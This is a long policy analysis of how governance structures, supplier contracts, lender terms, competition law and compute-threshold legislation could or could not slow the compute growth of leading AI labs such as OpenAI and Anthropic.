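OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent more than a year reviewing that plan and its revised replacement. Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarises her aims as keeping the pursuit of profit from diluting the safety mission, preserving the non-profit's control, and getting the non-profit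 a fair price. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and would not oppose the revised plan in court.

Both offices can now meet the non-profit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their monitoring. These rights would help a regulator notice trouble, but they don't restrict how much OpenAI spends on chips.

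Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, said the non-profit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooks the non-profit directors' dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but what followed supports his conclusion. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board took Altman back, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

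*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that draws a more general lesson from this episode. Fried and Reiter found only three for-profit businesses that had given outsiders the power to override investors to protect a mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. At Ben & Jerry's, independent directors stopped a licensee from selling in Israel, and the parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee permanent rights there. Fried and Reiter conclude that outsiders who use this power can bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Three companies are very few to generalise from, but this happened at two of them.

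Fried told Gioino that the 2025 terms constrain OpenAI's guardians no more than the old ones did, and that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax them if they hindered a stock market listing. A lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk has not undone the restructuring. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026.

### Anthropic's trust, before and after the listing

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets them elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the number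 of directors they could elect would rise over time.

Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried thought this made the arrangement workable, because trustees will not push too far if they expect investors to throw them out for it. But it also made the trust a weaker check on Anthropic's growth, since investors could remove trustees for restraining that growth.

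Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale to suppliers. That would pay for about three gigawatts of data centres at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

The trust now elects four of the seven directors. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that without extra votes the founders would have had limited influence, because each owned only a modest stake. Google, Amazon and the chip companies that bought shares in private sales hold a class without general voting rights.

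Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left. The power to override the trustees has therefore largely moved from outside investors to insiders. This protects the trust from shareholders who want faster growth, but managers who want faster growth could still override it.

### Who could refuse to buy more compute

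At both companies, the board could turn down a large compute contract, so the people who choose the directors have indirect power to stop one.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that concern safety. A data centre big enough to train a much more capable model is arguably a safety matter, though the committee would find it easier to object to the release of a particular model. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so most of the people who would have to refuse a purchase would already have approved it as company directors.

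Under Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a compute purchase, the trustees would have to elect directors who would vote against it, or replace those who would not. During 2026, when the trust already had the right to elect most of the board, Anthropic took on hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments. The trustees may well have thought these commitments fit Anthropic's safety mission because a careful developer should stay at the frontier.

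Public benefit status does little to help someone who objects to a company spending its profits on compute. It lets directors put a public purpose ahead of some profit, but they could use that freedom to buy compute as easily as to refuse it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make directors weigh the public interest, so other people whom the company's growth might harm cannot. Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends, Mowshowitz notes, so a payout cap like OpenAI's would not have affected its compute spending. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and by Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

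### The Microsoft–OpenAI contracts

Microsoft once had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud compute, so OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, which let OpenAI buy compute from others if Microsoft declined to supply it. The October 2025 contract removed that right too, and in it OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services.

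Both versions of the contract up to that point depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Several of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI, and from October 2025 an expert panel had to verify that it had. On 27 February 2026 the two companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged (Willison, 2026). Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms under which the remaining payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress.

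| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can buy compute | Any supplier | Any supplier, with Microsoft as primary partner |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
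| Compute thresholds on Microsoft | Apply before AGI is declared | Absent from the announcement |

The revenue share is a stronger limit on OpenAI's compute growth than most of the levies on profit. OpenAI owes it on every dollar of sales, even in a year when it reports a loss, and can't reduce it by buying chips. Press reports have put the rate at 20%, which would be $2 billion on the third quarter's revenue of $10 billion. In the growth model's worked case, giving up 20% of revenue lowers m from 0.7 to 0.5 and g from 0.45 to 0.25, so compute doubles in 33 months instead of 18.

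However, Microsoft also builds data centres, so it may still spend OpenAI's payments on compute. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have stopped paying once the panel verified AGI, which would have left it more money for compute just as its technology became most powerful. The April terms removed that condition but ended the payments in 2030, or sooner if they reach the total cap. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. That share was 20%, according to The Decoder, citing The Information.

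### A private limit on compute

The October 2025 contract also included a much rarer term, a private limit on another company's compute. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes these thresholds as limits that Microsoft had to stay within, so they were closer to a compute ceiling than to legal thresholds that only trigger duties.

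OpenAI described the thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but the companies gave no figure. If the limit was ten times the largest training run of October 2025, and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach it in about 20 months, around June 2027. A fixed compute limit becomes tighter as companies grow, unlike OpenAI's cap on returns, which became looser.

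The restriction applied only to Microsoft's work that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft could train a model of any size with its own methods. OpenAI presumably wanted the clause to stop its largest supplier from using OpenAI's research to overtake it, so it had a strong motive to check that Microsoft complied. It also had good reason to leave its own compute unlimited.

The April announcement doesn't mention the thresholds. They applied only until someone declared AGI, and the new terms appear to drop the AGI process, so it is unclear whether the thresholds still apply. The two companies could have removed them without asking anyone else.

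OpenAI's search for other suppliers also put pressure on the older terms. It planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows Microsoft's business for its customers. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. The April contract let OpenAI serve its products on any cloud.

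### Contracts that oblige a lab to buy

Most large contracts between labs and cloud companies set a minimum that the lab must spend. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The payments are due as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

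Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that these contracts are hard to leave. Anthropic can end one only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. The Amazon contract runs until April 2036.

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030. In the 12 months from the end of September 2026, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

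These contracts make it expensive for a lab to slow down. If Anthropic decided to use half as much compute next year for safety reasons, it would still owe the minimum payments and would have less revenue to pay them with. A court might excuse it from paying if a new law made the purchases illegal, but not if it slowed down voluntarily, so the contracts most discourage slowdowns that a board or a trust could choose by itself.

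Very little of the spending appears as hardware in Anthropic's own accounts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

Some contracts do let one side reduce the lab's compute. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and a rival developer. Once all the capacity is running, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. Three months at that rate is nearly as much as it spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Zinner reports that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI could then take away a large part of Anthropic's compute within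 months. SpaceXAI would lose a very large customer, and Anthropic could look for chips elsewhere, but the clause gives an outsider more immediate power over Anthropic's compute than Anthropic's own trust has.

Suppliers can also fail to deliver. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, noted in November 2026 that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. CoreWeave, a larger cloud company, has unsecured bonds that yield about 15%, compared with 8.5% on the riskiest debt in Anthropic's deal with Apollo. Even with plenty of money, Anthropic may have to wait for capacity because its suppliers can't borrow cheaply enough to build it.

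### What lenders restrict

Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises by the borrower that protect the lender. A covenant might bar a company from borrowing more than a certain multiple of its earnings, or from spending above an agreed amount while its finances are weak. A lender could in principle use covenants to slow a lab.

The financing terms set by Anthropic's suppliers mostly push it to buy more compute. Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that can be used only to pay rent on chips leased from Broadcom, so Anthropic never receives cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Borrowing this way is expensive. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so at 9% a debt of $1 billion would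 grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion works in a similar way. Anthropic receives the money in $5 billion steps as it reaches targets for the compute capacity it takes from Amazon. The chip company AMD likewise tied its investment to the delivery and use of its chips. A lab that slowed its purchases would lose access to this money.

Google's terms come closer to a restriction. Part of its financing depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can delay payment if Anthropic misses the targets. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them. Like an ordinary covenant, this kind of condition cuts off money when sales disappoint but lets a company with fast-growing sales keep buying compute.

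## Using competition law against a leader that buys up computing power

Competition law applies to companies whether or not they agree to it, whereas the parties to a contract can rewrite it by agreement, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can block takeovers, challenge exclusive contracts and sometimes break up a company. They already have the staff and legal powers to do this, and they can act against chip makers and cloud companies as well as AI labs.

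The argument for using these powers early is that keeping a market open is easier than restoring competition later. Once one company has most of the chips, customers and engineers, its rivals may never catch up. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, who used to run the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries about a dominant cloud company giving its own AI products better prices or preferential access to compute. It also cites the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who argue that market power in AI both lowers the wages of the workers AI displaces and raises the price of the AI.

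This argument relies most on competition law to limit chip purchases, but a company can buy an enormous number of chips without breaking that law.

### The FTC's study of the cloud partnerships

Much of what is known about the early deals between labs and cloud companies comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information about their partnerships. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand this without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied documents and written answers until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff removed confidential details, so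 many passages describe what a cloud company wrote without naming it.

By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares. Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. Internal documents confirmed that more than one of the partnerships also included revenue sharing, and some of the documents discussed the possibility of the cloud company buying its partner outright.

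Much of the investment came back to the investors. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. The FTC staff call this circular spending. It carries little risk for the cloud companies. One noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. The lab receives such an investment largely as compute, which raises f in the growth formula, but it can't spend the money with another supplier.

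Besides Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI, the staff found at least one contract that in effect stopped a lab from releasing a model itself until the model was available on its partner's cloud. Changing suppliers was also slow for technical reasons. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the companies announced the move.

The partnerships also affected who could get chips. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, and cloud companies gave their partners some discounts that were much larger than those they advertised. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce AI chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. Another document, from 2023, recorded that a cloud company could not serve a growing number of startups that needed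 chips in short bursts. These remarks date from a severe shortage, and the staff did not know whether supply to startups had improved since. They make it plausible that large partnerships left smaller developers without enough chips, but they don't show how many developers were affected or how badly.

The staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal. They listed three areas to watch: access to compute and engineers, the cost of changing suppliers, and the confidential information that cloud companies receive from labs. Two of the five commissioners voted to publish the study but dissented from that list. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about an industry. He also warned that the largest technology companies might try to control AI developers to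 blunt a competitive threat. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns and suggested examining in future whether contracts between these companies could restrict free speech.

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* read the two statements as a sign that scrutiny would increase. By August 2025 another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, was less sure. Its *Cloud and Competition Policy* suggested that the new administration's emphasis on AI dominance was changing the agency's priorities. The evidence fits the second view better. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any of the three partnerships, and the AI investigation that Bologa attributes to it concerns Arm, a processor designer. Microsoft and OpenAI ended their exclusive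 terms themselves.

### Growing by building capacity

Merger control covers the purchase of companies, shares and businesses. A lab that orders chips from Nvidia or rents them from a cloud company isn't buying a business, and American law exempts goods bought in the ordinary course of business from merger notification. That leaves the law against monopolisation, section 2 of the Sherman Act, under which the government must show that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by improper means, not just by growing because customers like its product.

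The most helpful precedent for restraining a leader is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945). Alcoa made more than 90% of the new aluminium in its market and argued that it had never excluded anyone. Judge Learned Hand answered that nothing had compelled it to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". He thought Alcoa kept newcomers out very effectively by meeting each one with capacity that was already running. A lab that reserves data centres years before its customers need them is doing something close to this.

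Hand's reasoning applied only to a company that already had a monopoly. He thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, doubted that 60 or 64% would be, and was certain that 33% was not. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together reach about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years, or 40% each if they were the same size. A court would probably look at sales of AI models rather than at compute, but the leader has several large rivals there too.

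The courts also did not order Alcoa to stop building. Competition came mainly because the government sold aluminium plants it had built during the Second World War to two new producers, Reynolds and Kaiser. By 1950 Alcoa had about half of American capacity.

In 1980, the FTC took a very different view of early expansion in a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper. Du Pont had a cheaper production process than its rivals and planned to supply most of the growth in demand. Its market share rose from about 30% in 1972 to 42% in 1977. The FTC's own lawyers accused Du Pont of reinvesting its profits to shut rivals out. They argued that it had built too far ahead of demand, refused to license its process, and set prices high enough to pay for new plants but low enough to discourage rivals from building theirs.

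The commissioners dismissed the complaint. Du Pont's expansion fitted its cost advantage and reasonable forecasts of demand, and the company had not sold below cost. The commissioners saw no reason to stop a company from using its efficiency to grow.

A leading AI lab would have an even easier defence than Du Pont, because customers have been buying its services as fast as it could add capacity. A prosecutor would need more, such as evidence that the lab bought chips mainly to keep them from rivals. The complaint about hoarding in the FTC study hints at such behaviour. But idle chips lose value quickly, and a lab with spare chips can always train another model on them, so unused capacity would be hard to find.

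### Outbidding rivals for chips

A leader can also hurt its rivals by paying more for chips than they can afford. The Supreme Court considered this tactic, called predatory bidding, in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007). Both companies ran sawmills that cut alder, a hardwood, and Weyerhaeuser bought about 65% of the alder logs in its region. Ross-Simmons went out of business and claimed that Weyerhaeuser had bid up the price of logs to destroy it. A jury awarded Ross-Simmons about $79 million, after the automatic tripling of damages in antitrust cases.

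The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict. It held that a company claiming predatory bidding must prove two things:

- A loss. The high bids must have raised the cost of making the buyer's product above what the product sold for.
- A way to recover the loss. There must be a dangerous probability that the buyer would later earn the money back by using its power over suppliers to pay less.

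The Court set a strict test because companies often bid high for innocent reasons. They may expect more customers, fear a future shortage, or use a process that needs more of the material. AI labs could give all these reasons for buying chips.

Amodei's toy model shows how hard it would be to prove the loss. The lab earns $150 billion from customers and spends $50 billion on compute to serve them and another $50 billion on compute to train new models. A bidding war would have to more than triple the price of compute before serving customers cost more in compute than they pay. If the court also counted training, any rise of more than half would produce a loss, because the lab's total compute bill would exceed $150 billion. Courts often compare prices with the costs that vary with each sale, which would favour leaving training out.

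OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, but a rival would have to show that overbidding for chips caused the loss. OpenAI could attribute the loss to research, staff pay and the cost of preparing for more customers.

Proving that the leader could recover its losses would be even harder. Weyerhaeuser could hope to pay less for logs once other mills had closed, because landowners would have few other buyers. A lab would have to force down the price of chips from Nvidia, the strongest seller in the industry, while Google, Meta and many others were still buying. OpenAI and Anthropic together use a fifth or less of the world's AI compute.

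The Court noted in a footnote that if the bidders also compete for the same customers, the winner might instead recover its losses by charging those customers more. That fits AI labs better than it fitted the sawmills. Suppose a lab with Anthropic's revenue, about $68 billion a year, overpaid for chips by $16 billion a year for two years. To earn that back in the next two years, it would have to charge about 24% more without losing any customers. This looks unlikely while Google still sells competing models.

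The test also does not restrict a leader that outbids its rivals because it earns more from each chip. A lab that makes $1.70 for every dollar of compute can still profit at a chip price that would make a lab earning $1.00 lose money. This lawful practice is probably the most common way for a fast-growing leader to win chips.

### Which deals count as mergers

Authorities have more power when a company buys another business or takes a large stake in one. They have examined many of the best-known AI deals:

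| Deal | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | EU | June 2024: no lasting control, so no merger review; questions about exclusivity continued |
| Microsoft's licence and hires from Inflection | UK | 4 September 2024: counted as a merger, and cleared |
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | UK | 27 September 2024: below the size needed for a review |
| Google's investment in Anthropic | UK | 19 November 2024: Google had no material influence |
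| Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai | EU | 20 December 2024: cleared without conditions |
| Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | UK | 5 March 2025: influence, but no change of control |
| Nvidia's licence and hires from Groq | US | Inquiry reported in September 2026 |
| Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | US | Inquiry reported in October 2026 |

None of the completed reviews blocked a deal or imposed conditions. Most of the investments avoided intervention because the investor did not control the lab. A cloud company can give a lab money and chips and take a share of its revenue without choosing its directors, especially if it holds non-voting shares. The reviews may have influenced Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership, but that decision did not reduce OpenAI's supply of compute.

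Companies can also take over most of what is valuable in a startup without buying it. The larger company pays to license the technology and hires the founder and leading engineers, while the startup continues under its old name with its remaining staff. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept that June and Google with Character.ai in August. The British competition authority's decision on Inflection shows that a regulator can treat such a deal as a merger, but the authority found little harm to competition and let the deal stand.

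The largest deal of this kind is Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired several executives, including Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department would have to argue that the arrangement worked as a merger even though Groq still exists and may license its technology to others. It could ask for fines but probably won't try to undo the deal, Stanciuc reports. The maximum penalty for failing to report a merger is roughly $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is 0.1% of what Nvidia paid.

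Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data, is a more conventional case because Nvidia has agreed to buy the whole company. Justice Department officials want to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key route for distributing AI and a way to hurt its rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, and on 4 December it still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Blocking the purchase might protect other chip makers, but it would not reduce the number of chips that any lab could buy.

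The Justice Department's older investigation of Nvidia could matter more for compute. It covers Nvidia's stakes in other companies and how it sells its chips, including whether it has pressured buyers. If Nvidia had to treat customers equally, a leading lab could no longer count on being served first. France's competition authority has its own Nvidia investigation, which was almost complete in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

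### The Run:ai ruling

European authorities may not be able to review some AI deals, because young AI companies often have little revenue even when their price is very high. The EU normally examines a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is $150 million, Bologa notes, so a $12.9 billion purchase of the company could fall below that threshold.

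The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among Nvidia chips, even though the deal was too small to require review under EU or Italian merger rules. Italy's competition authority used its power to call in smaller deals, then referred the case to the Commission. The Commission accepted it on 31 October 2024 and, as Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* reports, approved the purchase without conditions seven weeks later.

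Nvidia sued anyway. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025) summarises the company's two arguments. It argues first that Italy's request came too late. Second, it relies on a 2024 judgment about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, in which the EU's highest court stopped the Commission from taking cases that the referring country had no power to review itself. Nvidia says that a loosely defined power to call in deals after the fact shouldn't count as power to review them. Weil's *Catch me if you can* notes that Run:ai was the first case the Commission accepted in this way after the Illumina judgment.

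The EU's General Court is due to rule in the Nvidia case on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will lose its main way of reviewing takeovers of small companies with valuable technology. Germany and Austria, which can review some deals based on the price paid, could still refer those deals to the Commission. Either way, the ruling won't affect a lab's own orders for chips.

### Keeping chips and finance open to rivals

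An authority could challenge exclusive contracts to keep chips and finance available to everyone else, so that rivals grow fast enough to hold the leader's share down. It might then not need to stop the leader from growing. This is a better use of competition law than trying to limit the leader's capacity under Alcoa, because courts are used to judging such contracts.

Suppose chip makers produce 100 units a year and the leader buys 40 of them. Half of those come from a supplier that has promised to sell to nobody else. If an authority ends that promise and rivals win 10 of the 20 units, the leader's purchases fall to 30 and its rivals' rise from 60 to 70, while the total stays at 100. But a leader with more cash than its rivals might outbid them for all 20 units, which would probably be lawful under *Weyerhaeuser*.

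OpenAI's old exclusive contract with Microsoft restricted the buyer instead. Ending it gave other cloud companies a new customer and OpenAI more compute. In October 2025, a new contract removed Microsoft's right of first refusal, and within a week OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. If a competition authority had ended the exclusivity in 2023, it would have helped a leading lab grow sooner.

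Minimum spending commitments are harder to judge. Without them, Anthropic could move its business to a cheaper or faster supplier, but it could also buy less if it decided to slow down. To challenge any of these contracts in an American court, the government would usually have to show that they shut competitors out of a large part of the market, often 40% or more. One lab's contracts are unlikely to do that, though a dominant supplier's contracts with many customers might.

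The Google search case shows how cautious a court can be even after the government wins. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department first asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that request in March 2025 because a forced sale could have unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini AI app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but Google kept its stake in Anthropic.

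Mehta gave weight to the money flowing into AI companies, which he thought were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades. In that respect, heavy spending on compute by OpenAI and Anthropic was good for competition. Competition authorities generally want more output at lower prices, so a successful remedy should lead to more AI, and probably more compute. Stan reports that the Justice Department told Reuters it would continue to prioritise the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. A competition authority can still be an ally to people who fear the leader's dominance, but probably not to those who fear very capable models.

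An authority could slow the leader most directly by restricting investment from its suppliers. Amazon, Broadcom and AMD all offer money that depends on purchases of their own products, and an authority could argue that this shuts out other suppliers. Suppose suppliers provided half of the $30 billion a year of outside money in the growth model's worked case. If an authority blocked their share, the growth rate g would fall from 0.75 to 0.60, and the lab's compute would double in 14 months instead of 11. The lab would then look for the missing $15 billion elsewhere, and Anthropic could readily draw on the cash from its recent listing.

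## Compute thresholds and licences in law

Since 2023, lawmakers have written rules that apply to an AI company based on how much compute it uses to train a model. Most of these rules set a compute threshold, an amount above which legal duties begin. Some proposals would go further and require a company to get a licence from a public authority before it trained or released a model or ran a data centre.

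### Why lawmakers count operations

The laws measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its training takes. A developer can calculate this number before training starts. For example, if 100,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A regulator can therefore learn that a very large model is coming before anyone can test what it does.

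*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) sets out other advantages. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which a government can track. In pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, performance also improves fairly predictably with more compute and data, so a government can roughly estimate in advance how capable a model will be from the size of the run. Only a few rich companies can afford the biggest runs, so a high threshold spares universities, startups and users.

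### What the thresholds require

The table compares four of the main rules.

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Report training runs, security measures and safety tests to the government | None set in the order | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
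| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |

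Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

None of these rules forbids a company from buying or using more compute. A lab that publishes its framework and reports its incidents may train a model 100 times larger the following year. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP brings the same duties as one just above 10²⁶. The European Commission can tell a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but the developer keeps its chips and can keep training models.

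The American order came closest to dealing with hardware. Besides large training runs, it covered data centres able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Owners only had to report these data centres, but the government could have used the reports to track how fast the leader's compute was growing, which it would need to know to enforce any limit. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025.

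### How large the fines are

Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.0015% of that, and even a hundred such fines, for separate violations, would total 0.15%. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million for a repeat violation, or 0.04% of annual revenue.

The European fine is far larger, at about $2 billion (three per cent of $68 billion), or roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic spends on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. That gives a lab good reason to comply, but compliance costs much less than the fine and leaves the lab free to keep growing, so even a well-enforced threshold would hardly slow the leader.

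### The first licensing proposals

OpenAI's Sam Altman told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke licences. That September, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Congress enacted neither proposal. A later bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models (the most capable ones), advanced chips and rented computing infrastructure, which would have put cloud companies under the same office as the labs they supply.

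In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would ban developers from releasing a covered model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes as enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is now doubtful, because a full year at the minimum rate would cost $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's sales. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

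### The bills before Congress in late 2026

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and put heavier duties on bigger developers. Developers that had over $5 billion of revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years would have to give an independent auditor continuing access to their records. The bill would license these auditors but not models.

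Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the clause sets out no grounds for refusing the statement, which mainly gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day.

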